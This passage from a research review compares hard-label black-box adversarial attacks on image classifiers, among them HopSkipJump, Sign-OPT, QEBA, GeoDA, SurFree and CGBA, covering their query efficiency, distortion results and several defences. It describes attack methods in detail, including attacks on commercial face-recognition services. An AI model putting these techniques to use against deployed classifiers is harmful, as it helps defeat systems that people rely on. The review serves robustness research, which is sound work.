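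The signs carry no magnitudes, so a direction that reduces g by 0.1 counts as much as one that reduces it by 0.0001. In many dimensions, this loses surprisingly little accuracy. If g is smooth, the cosine between the sign estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(2Q/(πd + 2Q)), where d is the number of values in the image. When Q is much smaller than d, matching the accuracy of exact slopes takes about 1.6 (π/2) times as many directions. Since each direction takes about a tenth as many queries, the net saving is about sixfold. That agrees with the overall reduction of 5 to 10 times that Cheng and colleagues reported, although the calculation leaves out the line search.

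Cheng and colleagues used the saved queries to make each estimate more accurate. They set Q to 200 after tuning it on a few examples, so one estimate in Sign-OPT takes about as many queries as one in OPT but draws on ten times as many directions. This raises the cosine from about 0.16 to 0.37 for an MNIST image and from about 0.012 to 0.029 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Smaller values of Q slowed progress but did not change the final distortion.

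The Sign-OPT paper also tested a variant, SVM-OPT, to try to extract more information from the same labels. SVM-OPT finds the shortest vector that agrees with all Q signs, which is the problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two classes of points. It performed about as well as simple averaging, so the paper used Sign-OPT for its main comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues proved that after T steps the expected length of the gradient of g is at most of order

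√d/√T + d/√Q.

The proof assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, and that the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak. The first term of the bound shrinks as the attack runs, but the second, d/√Q, shrinks only if the attacker uses more directions per step. With Q = 200 and d = 150,528, the second term is about 10,600 before constant factors. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at the settings Cheng and colleagues used on ImageNet, and the evidence for Sign-OPT there is experimental.

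### HopSkipJump: probing around a boundary point

HopSkipJump also gets one sign per query, but it places its probes around a point on the boundary. Chen and colleagues presented it as an improvement on Boundary Attack, which discards every rejected move. In HopSkipJump, the probes that land on the wrong side help locate the boundary.

Let x* be the original image and t the number of the round. Each round has four steps:

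1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, and stop at a misclassified point x_t very close to the boundary.
2. Query 100√t points at a tiny distance δ from x_t in random directions u_b. Score each φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of φ_b u_b estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Jump from x_t in this direction. The first trial step has length ‖x_t − x*‖/√t, and the attack halves it until the new image gets a wrong label.
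4. Start the next round from the new image, with a binary search back towards the original.

The jump in step 3 often takes the image further from the original. It still helps because the line from the new image back to the original usually meets the boundary at a point closer to the original than the previous one.

On a 224 by 224 colour image, the first round takes about 130 queries, of which 26 are for the binary search. Later rounds use more probes because they need a more accurate direction, so a budget of 5,000 queries allows about 16 rounds. HopSkipJump also takes less time per query than Boundary Attack, because an attacker can submit all the probes in a round at once, whereas each step of Boundary Attack depends on the label from the previous one.

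The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so more probes can fall on one side than the other. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the image's distance from the original. A random probe of this length typically moves towards or away from the boundary by only δ/√d, which is about the size of the binary search's remaining error. Suppose x_t is slightly too deep in the misclassified region and 70 of 100 probes get a wrong label. The average score is 0.4. Chen and colleagues subtract it from every score, so the 70 count as 0.6 each and the 30 as −1.4 each. The two sides then have equal total weight, and the estimate varies less from one batch of probes to another.

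For the maximum norm, the attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimated direction. It then returns to the boundary by limiting how far any single value may differ from the original. Boundary Attack has no maximum-norm version, because Brendel and colleagues designed it for the Euclidean norm.

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are more alike than their descriptions suggest. HopSkipJump turns the search direction when it jumps from x_t and then returns along the line to the original. Where the boundary is smooth, the direction in which g falls fastest is the one that leads most directly into the misclassified region, minus the component that points straight away from the original. That component doesn't turn the line, so with perfect estimates both attacks would turn it the same way. They differ in where they probe, how far they move and how they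 divide their queries.

The theory again guarantees less than the method achieves in practice. Chen and colleagues proved that their updates converge to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, as it must at the nearest boundary point. That point may not be the nearest, however, because the line can also meet more distant parts of the boundary at a right angle. The proof assumes exact gradients and step sizes that shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, whereas the attack uses estimated gradients and sets q to 1/2, just outside that range. They also proved that the average estimate approaches the true direction as δ shrinks. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that none of this gives a convergence rate for the label-only attack.

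### HopSkipJump against the first two attacks

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and OPT, using the published code and suggested settings for each. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 100 images from ten ImageNet classes. The models were a small convolutional network on MNIST, ResNet and DenseNet on the two CIFAR datasets, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The cap was 25,000 queries. These are the median Euclidean distortions on ImageNet:

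| | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the lowest median distance in all 72 comparisons that Chen and colleagues tabulated, which covered both norms, both goals, six pairings of model and dataset, and three query budgets. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it did better with 5,000 queries than either older attack did with 20,000. Half of the comparisons use the maximum norm, which Boundary Attack was not designed for, so HopSkipJump's wins there are weak evidence against it.

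HopSkipJump's lead over Boundary Attack was smallest on easy tasks with large budgets. On MNIST at 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's untargeted median distortion was 1.48 and Boundary Attack's was 1.50. The evidence is therefore more about speed than the smallest distortion each attack can eventually reach. Chen and colleagues noted that even HopSkipJump was still improving on ImageNet at 25,000 queries.

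A separate team later confirmed HopSkipJump's advantage over Boundary Attack on more models. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compared the two attacks on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with four models per dataset and up to 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump had the lower mean distortion in all 88 comparisons. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, an ImageNet model, its mean distortion after 10,000 queries was 4.02, compared with 31.37 for Boundary Attack. Ma and colleagues were promoting their own attack, which builds on HopSkipJump, so they had no obvious reason to favour HopSkipJump over Boundary Attack.

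They didn't run OPT, so Chen and colleagues' experiment remains the main direct evidence that HopSkipJump beats it. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks, also describes HopSkipJump as better than OPT, but it restates the earlier finding without testing it again.

### Sign-OPT against the first two attacks

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 random ImageNet images. They reported that Sign-OPT's median distortion fell below 3.0 in under 30,000 queries, while the other attacks needed more than 200,000. At 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT had brought 50% of images below 3.0, and its mean distortion was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for OPT. At 160,000 queries, its success rate was 90%, compared with 34% for OPT.

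At 4,000 queries on ImageNet, the biased Boundary Attack did better than Sign-OPT, with a lower mean distortion (16.69 against 23.19) and a higher success rate (12% against 8%), even though Cheng and colleagues had switched off its surrogate bias to keep the comparison fair. But it almost stopped improving after that, and its success rate was still 12% at 160,000 queries.

The figure of 200,000 queries is hard to reconcile with other results for Boundary Attack. Three teams ran it without a target class on ResNet-50, each with about 100 ImageNet images:

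| | Queries | Boundary Attack's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 | median 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30,000 | mean 17.40, with 16.6% of images below 3.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 100,000 | mean of at most about 2.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 160,000 | mean 4.62, with 41.6% of images below 3.0 |

The value for Dong and colleagues is converted from their mean squared change, assuming 224 by 224 images. A median of 2.71 means that at least half of the images were below 3.0 after 20,000 queries, while only a sixth were below 3.0 after 30,000 in Cheng and colleagues' runs. A few difficult images could explain a gap between a mean and a median, but they can't explain this difference in success rates.

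Cheng and colleagues used the version of Boundary Attack in Foolbox, a library of attacks, and Chen and colleagues used publicly available code with its suggested settings. Neither paper explains the difference. Boundary Attack's success rates, such as 16.6% and 41.6%, can't come from exactly 100 images, which would give whole-number percentages. All the other label-only attacks in that comparison have whole-number rates. Boundary Attack may have run on a different number of images, or some of its runs may have failed.

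If Chen and colleagues' result is typical, Boundary Attack gets below 3.0 in about as many queries as Sign-OPT, and the sevenfold lead disappears. Ma and colleagues found Sign-OPT far ahead on ResNet-101 at 10,000 queries, with a mean of 6.05 against 31.37, but Boundary Attack was still improving fast. Its mean had fallen from 56.5 at 5,000 queries to 44.2 at 8,000. In Chen and colleagues' runs, most of its improvement came between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so a test that stops at 10,000 misses much of it. The evidence that Sign-OPT beats Boundary Attack on ImageNet is therefore good up to 10,000 queries but rather weak above that. HopSkipJump's lead is better supported, because it holds even in the experiment where Boundary Attack did best.

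Ma and colleagues also found an exception on small images. On GDAS, a CIFAR-10 model whose architecture came from an automated search, Boundary Attack was ahead of Sign-OPT at 1,000 queries (2.72 against 4.16) and at 2,000 (2.51 against 3.26), but Sign-OPT was ahead at 5,000.

The case against OPT is more consistent. Sign-OPT minimises the same g with tests that need fewer queries, so there is good reason to expect it to do better, and it had lower distortion than OPT at every budget in Cheng and colleagues' table. OPT also did badly against Boundary Attack when teams other than its developers ran it. With 100,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, Dong and colleagues found a mean squared change of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for OPT, about 12 times Boundary Attack's 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The Evolutionary Attack reached 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. At 5,000 queries, however, OPT was ahead of Boundary Attack, as it was in Chen and colleagues'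 runs.

The 2019 papers did not settle which of the new attacks was best. Cheng and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the two needed similar numbers of queries and Sign-OPT sometimes reached a slightly lower distortion. Ma and colleagues later ran both attacks on ImageNet, with mixed results. In targeted attacks at 10,000 queries, the mean distortion on Inception-v3 was 29.4 for Sign-OPT and 30.4 for HopSkipJump, while on ResNet-101 it was 19.2 for Sign-OPT and 16.9 for HopSkipJump.

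### Whether the older attacks ran at their best

All these comparisons used existing code for the older attacks. Chen and colleagues used the suggested settings, and Dong and colleagues used the defaults. This protects against deliberately handicapping the older attacks, but default settings may suit a different goal from the one being tested.

Brunner and colleagues found this to be a problem for Boundary Attack. They replaced the default starting steps of 1% with a 5% sideways step and a 0.2% inward step, because this change made trial images more likely to keep the wrong label. They also dropped the original rule for adjusting the steps, because with fewer than 15,000 queries its success counts were too noisy and it did more harm than good. In their version, the steps shrink after each failure and return to full size after a success or 50 failures in a row.

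With these changes, Boundary Attack seemed to do better than in earlier papers, although Brunner and colleagues said their choice of starting images might also be responsible. They didn't publish a run with the default settings for comparison, so it is unknown how much those settings had hurt Boundary Attack's earlier results. The harm would have been mainly in tests with small query budgets, where Boundary Attack looked worst, but it is unlikely to explain all of HopSkipJump's lead. At 5,000 queries on ImageNet, Boundary Attack's median distortion was 14 times HopSkipJump's.

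The same retuning makes Brunner and colleagues' result for OPT less reliable. In their targeted test, OPT succeeded on 7% of images and Boundary Attack on 33%, and they wrote that their experiment did not confirm OPT's reported advantage. But they had adapted Boundary Attack to a budget of 15,000 queries, while they ran OPT with its recommended settings, which its developers had tested mostly with far larger budgets. OPT as published was a poor choice for this task, but the test doesn't show how well it could have done if tuned as carefully.

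### Defended models

The new attacks depend on finding the boundary precisely, and some defences blur it. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against one called region-based classification, which labels many random points around an input and returns the majority label. The same input can then get different labels if it is near the boundary, which made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable. They had to stop the search much earlier, once the interval had shrunk to 1% of its starting length. With that change, the attack found adversarial examples with a Euclidean distortion below 3.0 for 93% of MNIST images, using 2,000 queries per image.

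Boundary Attack was no better at testing defences. Given enough queries, it nearly matched HopSkipJump's Euclidean distortion on the three defences that Chen and colleagues tried, but with only 1,000 queries it produced no adversarial examples within their distortion limits. It also failed to reduce the maximum norm of the perturbation, so it couldn't properly test defences designed for that norm.

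Some later researchers still kept Boundary Attack as a check. In *PredCoin*, Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021) designed a defence to spoil the estimates that HopSkipJump relies on. A second network flags inputs that resemble an attacker's probes. For flagged inputs, the system returns the model's second choice of label half the time, so the signs of the probes tend to cancel out. Guo and colleagues tested the defence against HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and a fourth label-only attack, and reported better robustness against all of them. It made sense to include Boundary Attack because it doesn't average probes, so a defence that only spoiled the average might not have stopped it.

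## 2020–2026: using the shape of the boundary and searching fewer dimensions

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT need only one query to test a direction, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so a hundred tests give an estimate almost at right angles to the true gradient. From 2020, researchers reduced the number of queries in two ways. One was subspace sampling, which draws trial directions from a smaller space, such as the image's low frequencies. The other relied on evidence that a deep network's decision boundary is often nearly flat close to an image. Attacks that use these ideas get useful results with a few hundred to a few thousand queries.

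### Drawing directions from a smaller space

Brunner and colleagues and Dong and colleagues had already drawn the random walk's moves from smooth or low-resolution patterns. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, did the same for HopSkipJump's gradient estimate and kept the rest of that attack. The random probes come from one of three subspaces:

- The spatial version draws a random change at 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it by interpolation.
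- The frequency version uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. It draws random values for the slowest waves and leaves out the rest.
- The intrinsic version computes gradients on five models that the attacker owns and keeps the directions in which those gradients vary most.

Each subspace has 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. Li and colleagues proved that, for very small probes at right angles to one another, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

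c · ρ · √(B/n),

where B is the number of probes, n is the dimension of the subspace and ρ is the length of the part of the gradient inside the subspace, as a fraction of its full length. The factor c is about 0.8 when n is large. With 100 probes in the full space, the cosine is about 0.02. In the smaller space, Li and colleagues found that ρ could reach 0.5, which makes the cosine about 0.04. They gave it as 0.06, but that is above their own theorem's upper limit of 0.052. Even a doubling is valuable, because matching it in the full space would take four times as many probes.

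The gain depends on the gradient being concentrated in smooth patterns. A subspace of 9,408 random directions would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length, which would exactly cancel the benefit of the smaller n.

Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with 50 image pairs from ImageNet and 50 from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. HopSkipJump was the only baseline, because it had already beaten Boundary Attack, OPT and Limited attack by a wide margin. These are the ImageNet success rates, with the distortion limits converted to Euclidean distance:

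| Limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA, spatial | QEBA, frequency | QEBA, intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

With 50 pairs, most differences between the three subspaces are too small to matter. The lead over HopSkipJump is much larger, and an independent experiment supports it. Ma and colleagues ran the spatial version on four ImageNet models at six budgets from 300 to 10,000 queries, and its mean distortion was lower than HopSkipJump's in all 24 comparisons. At 10,000 queries on ResNet-101, the mean was 11.5 for the spatial version and 16.9 for HopSkipJump.

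Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. Uploaded images allow only 256 levels per colour, so rounding alters the tiny probes. They therefore averaged the rounded changes instead of the intended ones. On Face++, HopSkipJump's image still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries, while QEBA's changes were smaller and smoother. This is more an illustration than a test, because they used only one image pair per service.

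However, a smaller space may exclude the nearest adversarial example. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of the low-frequency space for its own attack on 100 images, and the best size depended on the number of queries. After 1,000 queries, the median distortion was 4.81 with about 1,000 dimensions and 10.49 with 84,672. After 10,000 queries, it was 1.41 with the smaller space and 1.19 with the larger, while an intermediate space of 9,408 dimensions gave the lowest median, 0.88.

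The type of subspace matters too. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) compared several in attacks limited to 1,000 queries. Using every pixel gave a mean distortion of 17.20. Keeping only the lowest 25% of frequencies of the whole image raised it to 21.23, while keeping 25% of the frequencies in separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as in JPEG, reduced it to 9.93.

### GeoDA: treating the boundary as flat

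The shortest route from a point to a flat surface is along the surface's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, built an untargeted attack on this fact. GeoDA estimates the normal in much the same way as HopSkipJump, but then searches from the original image instead of the boundary point:

1. Find a point on the boundary.
2. Query random points around it and average them with their signs to estimate the normal.
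3. Start at the original image and move along the estimated normal until the label changes. Use the crossing as the next boundary point.

One round of GeoDA would find the smallest possible distortion if the boundary were flat and the estimate of its normal were exact. Real boundaries curve and estimates are noisy, so GeoDA repeats the process. Rahmati and colleagues proved that, with exact normals, the distortion converges to the minimum as long as the boundary's radius of curvature is greater than its distance from the image. Although this proof still assumes unlimited queries, its result is stronger than HopSkipJump's, which guarantees only a point where the line to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle.

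Rahmati and colleagues worked out how GeoDA should divide a limited number of queries between rounds. A rough estimate of the boundary's normal is good enough early on because there is so much distortion left to remove, but later rounds need better estimates. If each round leaves a fraction λ of the excess distortion, the number of queries should grow by a factor of λ^(−2/3) per round. They chose λ = 0.6 after trying several values on ten images, so each round uses about 1.4 times as many queries as the last. Starting with 70 queries in the first round, GeoDA completes about ten rounds in 5,000 queries.

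They compared GeoDA with Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and qFool, an earlier attack that also uses the normal, on 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-50. They left out OPT because HopSkipJump had already beaten it. These are the median Euclidean distortions:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | qFool | HopSkipJump | GeoDA, full space | GeoDA, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.92 | 16.05 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 |
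| 5,000 | 24.67 | 7.52 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 |
| 20,000 | 5.13 | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The last three columns help separate the effects of the two ideas. At 1,000 queries, GeoDA in the full space had 19% less distortion than HopSkipJump, and switching to low frequencies removed another 31%. At 20,000 queries, that switch made a difference of only 5%.

GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJump at large query budgets did not hold up in later tests. Reza and colleagues, whose team included two of GeoDA's developers, compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. GeoDA was ahead at 1,000 queries (8.41 against 13.42, where lower is better) but behind at 20,000 (2.20 against 1.79). Maho and colleagues also found it behind at 10,000 queries, with a mean of 4.63 against 3.48. Both teams used the low-frequency version of GeoDA, so its restricted search space may partly explain these results. The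 evidence that GeoDA beats HopSkipJump is good up to about 5,000 queries but poor beyond that.

GeoDA also has trouble when the misclassified region is narrow, because a line along the normal can miss it completely. This is why it does not support targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues point out that moving an image far enough in almost any direction will make the model misclassify it, but it is hard to find a direction that reaches one particular class.

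### SurFree: no gradient estimate

While an attack is estimating a gradient, its best image does not improve. Maho and colleagues noticed that this produced long plateaus in plots of distortion against queries, which is a serious waste when the budget is 500 queries. SurFree does not estimate gradients. It tries random directions and uses the flat-boundary assumption to reduce distortion as much as possible with each one.

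The search takes place in a plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and one random direction. If the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary point is at (10, 0), the current distortion is 10. A flat boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through (10, 0). If the line's normal is at 24° to the horizontal axis, the nearest point on the line is 10 cos 24° ≈ 9.14 from the original, along the normal.

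The attacker doesn't know the angle, but does know that if it were θ, the nearest point would be at distance 10 cos θ in direction θ. With d for the current distortion, u for the unit vector towards the boundary point and v for the random direction, this candidate is

z(θ) = x₀ + d cos θ (cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

The candidates lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. A candidate gets a wrong label exactly when θ is between 0° and the true angle, so a binary search can find that angle. SurFree first tries 30°, 20° and 10° on alternate sides:

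| Query | Angle | Distortion | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 8.66 | correct |
| 2 | −30° | 8.66 | correct |
| 3 | 20° | 9.40 | wrong |
| 4 | 25° | 9.06 | correct |
| 5 | 22.5° | 9.24 | wrong |
| 6 | 23.75° | 9.15 | wrong |

Six queries have reduced the distortion from 10 to 9.15, which is within 0.2% of the best possible in this plane. If all six starting angles fail, SurFree abandons the direction, reduces the largest angle by 2%, and draws another direction at right angles to up to 100 earlier ones.

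These gains shrink as the attack proceeds. Suppose the boundary's true normal has a cosine of 0.1 with u and 0.05 with v. The best angle in the plane is then 27°, which reduces the distortion by 11%. Once the cosine with u has risen to 0.5, a v whose cosine is still 0.05 gives an angle of only 6° and a reduction of 0.5%. An attack that estimates the normal can combine many small components into one move, which probably explains why such attacks catch up.

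Maho and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet images, and started every attack from the same adversarial example. They left out Boundary Attack and OPT as less efficient than the three baselines they kept. The success rates were:

| Limit | Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| | 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
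| | 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 5 | 500 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| | 1,000 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| | 2,000 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

SurFree's advantage was clearest at 500 queries. By 2,000 queries, it led the best baseline by only three percentage points, and from about 3,750 queries QEBA had the lower mean distortion. At 10,000 queries, QEBA's mean distortion was 2.09 and SurFree's was 2.72. Part of SurFree's early lead came from its JPEG-style blocks. With the whole-image transform that QEBA and GeoDA use, SurFree stayed ahead for only about 800 queries.

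When the boundary is curved, the best point in the plane is not on the circle. Maho and colleagues tried to correct for this by finding a third boundary point and fitting a parabola through all three. On MNIST, the correction sometimes helped a lot, but it required two more binary searches per direction and slowed the attack overall. Assuming a flat boundary worked better for small query budgets, at least on that dataset.

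Maho and colleagues also traced these methods to research on digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image's owner. An attacker who learns only whether a detector finds the mark in an image faces much the same problem. Since 1997, that research had used gradient estimates, smaller search spaces, and binary search to reach the detector's boundary.

### CGBA: a semicircle guided by the normal

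CGBA combines SurFree's circular path with GeoDA's estimate of the normal. According to *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), CGBA searches a plane containing the estimated normal instead of the random direction SurFree uses. It estimates the normal with probes drawn from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, using 30 in the first round and 30√t in round t. It then tests points on the semicircle at 45°, 67.5° and so on until one gets the correct label, and uses binary search to find where the label changes.

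This makes the attack less sensitive to errors in the estimated normal. In the example above, if the attacker estimated the normal at 60° instead of 24°, GeoDA would follow the 60° line and meet the boundary at a distance of 11.29, further from the original than its starting point. CGBA would search the semicircle in the same plane and still reach 9.14. No point on the semicircle is further from the original than the current boundary point, so a round can't increase the distortion.

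Strong curvature causes a different problem. Suppose the original is still at (0, 0) and the boundary point at (10, 0), but the misclassified region in the plane is a disc of radius 2 whose normal at the boundary point is at 60° to the horizontal axis. A flat boundary with this normal would allow a distortion of 5, but the nearest point of the disc is 9.14 away. GeoDA's line at 60° misses the disc. CGBA's semicircle leaves the disc at about 16°, which gives a distortion of 9.61.

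Reza and colleagues designed the variant CGBA-H for such cases. It halves the angle of the estimated normal until the point on the semicircle gets a wrong label, then moves straight towards the original. In the example, 30° fails and 15° works, and the straight search ends at 9.45. This is better than CGBA's result but still some way from the best point.

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. It curved slightly in the untargeted attacks and strongly around a narrow region in the targeted ones. The main results are consistent with these plots. The table gives median distortions on ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones. AHA is an earlier attack that uses its past queries to choose new samples.

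| | Queries | HopSkipJump | SurFree | AHA | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 13.42 | 8.44 | – | 6.03 | 5.78 |
| | 5,000 | 3.76 | 2.65 | – | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| | 20,000 | 1.79 | 0.97 | – | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 64.27 | – | 56.55 | 78.99 | 56.01 |
| | 5,000 | 34.58 | – | 23.04 | 41.71 | 21.83 |
| | 20,000 | 7.99 | – | 8.23 | 5.38 | 4.03 |

CGBA did worse than HopSkipJump in targeted attacks at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, where the boundary's curvature hurts it most, but was ahead by 20,000 queries. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attack has found a closer boundary point.

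The comparison with HopSkipJump overstates what the semicircle contributes, because HopSkipJump searched all 150,528 dimensions while CGBA searched 9,408. QEBA, which is HopSkipJump with a subspace of that size, would have been the natural baseline, but Reza and colleagues did not include it. Their test of subspace sizes gives a rough idea of how much the semicircle and the smaller subspace each contribute. At 5,000 queries, CGBA's median was 2.07 with 84,672 dimensions and 1.49 with 9,408, compared with 3.76 for HopSkipJump. This suggests that the semicircle accounts for most of the gain at that budget, although the HopSkipJump comparison and the subspace test used different samples of images.

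A better starting point also helps targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues tried 50 random images of the target class instead of one and kept the direction with the closest boundary. This cut the initial distortion from about 85 to below 55 for roughly 110 extra queries. Any of the other attacks could choose its starting point the same way.

It is less clear how these attacks should fare against adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples. CGBA did much better than the baselines on one such model, and Reza and colleagues suggest that the training had flattened the boundary. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that such models can instead overfit and end up with a much more curved boundary. Neither group measured the boundary's curvature in the defended models it attacked, so the good results don't settle the question.

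### Tangent Attack, Triangle Attack and TtBA

Tangent Attack, by Ma and colleagues, changes only one step of HopSkipJump, the jump along the estimated normal. It jumps instead to the point where a line from the original just touches an imaginary hemisphere centered on the current boundary point. On a flat boundary with an exact normal, this is the best point on the hemisphere. If the original is 6 units from a flat boundary and 10 from the current boundary point, a jump of length 5 reduces the distortion from 10 to 7.42 with HopSkipJump and to 6.52 with Tangent Attack. A second version, for curved boundaries, uses half an ellipsoid instead of a hemisphere.

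Tangent Attack's measured gains are smaller. After 10,000 queries on ResNet-101, its mean distortion in targeted attacks was 15.4, compared with 16.9 for HopSkipJump. In untargeted attacks it was slightly worse, at 4.11 against 4.02. Adding a subspace helped targeted attacks more than adding the tangent did. QEBA, which uses a subspace, reached 11.5 on the same model, and combining the subspace with the tangent gave 10.8. Ma and colleagues report that Tangent Attack's distortion in the maximum norm is about the same as HopSkipJump's, which is unsurprising because the tangent construction is based on Euclidean distance.

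*Triangle Attack* (2021) forms a triangle from the original image, the current adversarial example and the next candidate, and uses the law of sines to calculate the candidate's distortion from two of the angles. It does not estimate a gradient or keep its images on the boundary. A candidate with a 90° angle would lie on SurFree's circle, but Triangle Attack adjusts this angle according to whether earlier candidates succeeded. It draws its directions from the lowest 10% of frequencies. The attack compares well with other label-only attacks only at small query budgets, though *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) calls it one of the most query-efficient. In Reza and colleagues' untargeted test on ResNet-50, its median distortion was 6.26 at 1,000 queries, better than SurFree's 8.44. At 20,000 queries it was 4.73, the worst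 of all the attacks they ran.

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) combines the current direction with the estimated normal, using a weight k. A binary search finds the "bridge" value of k, at which the boundary is as far away as in the current direction. The boundary should be closer between the current direction and the bridge, and Wang and colleagues observed that two-thirds of the bridge value is nearly optimal. This rule comes from experiments, so it could fail on a boundary with an unfamiliar shape. They tested the attack on five datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported better results than earlier attacks on most datasets and models.

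### Model-guided and evolutionary searches

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack designed to use at most 1,000 queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems that allow few measurements. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the result of each possible query and how uncertain that prediction is, and the attack picks the query with the highest expected improvement. Bayesian optimisation works badly in many dimensions, so the attack searches only low-frequency values, at most a few hundred to about a thousand of them.

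Most of the attacks above start with a large distortion and reduce it. This attack fixes a distortion limit and searches within it until the classifier mislabels the image. Every query before then returns the same result, so the attack's model learns only which points have failed and steers the search towards points far from them. The choice of subspace therefore matters a great deal. On ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 20, the attack succeeded on 67% of images when it searched over low-frequency waves and on 33% when it searched over random directions.

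Sign-OPT succeeded on 44% of images in the same test, and on 56% when Shukla and colleagues had it search a low-frequency subspace too. So about half of the Bayesian attack's lead over Sign-OPT came from the subspace. The perturbation limit was also large, equivalent to changing every value by 5% of its range. At a limit of 5, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 20% of images and Sign-OPT on 14%. Successful Bayesian runs averaged about 60 queries and Sign-OPT's more than 800, but these averages exclude failed runs.

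The same experiment is weak evidence for keeping the oldest baselines at very small query budgets. With 1,000 queries and a distortion limit of 10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 14.8% of images, Boundary Attack on 15.4% and OPT on 15.8%. But HopSkipJump did unusually badly here. Chen and colleagues had found a median distortion of 9.75 for it at 1,000 queries on the same architecture, so at least half of their images were under 10. The difference may come from the settings or the starting points.

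*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, an attack that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them and fits the next distribution to the best. Dong and colleagues' Evolutionary Attack used a simple version of CMA-ES with one new candidate per round. DACES usually draws 23, at a resolution as low as 14 by 14 pixels, and ranks them by distortion, with a large penalty for any that the model still labels correctly.

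Querying all 23 candidates every time would take many queries. DACES therefore queries only the candidate closest to the original and, as long as that one is misclassified, treats the rest as misclassified too. Once the closest candidate is classified correctly, DACES queries about 30% of the group, and when most of those have crossed the boundary, it queries the whole group. Duwe and colleagues say that this allows 80% more rounds within the same query budget.

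Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with 30,000 queries on 200 images for each of seven ImageNet models, three of them adversarially trained. They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distortion against queries, so a lower score is better. DACES had the lowest average, 146,000, followed by HopSkipJump with 186,000, the Evolutionary Attack with 255,000, Triangle Attack with 257,000 and CGBA-H with 304,000. CGBA-H's results varied widely between models; it was the best attack on three of the seven and the worst on three others. Duwe and colleagues used CGBA-H because CGBA "failed in most cases", although Reza and colleagues had reported good results for CGBA on the same architectures. The failures seem more likely to come from a difference in settings or implementation than from a general weakness in CGBA.

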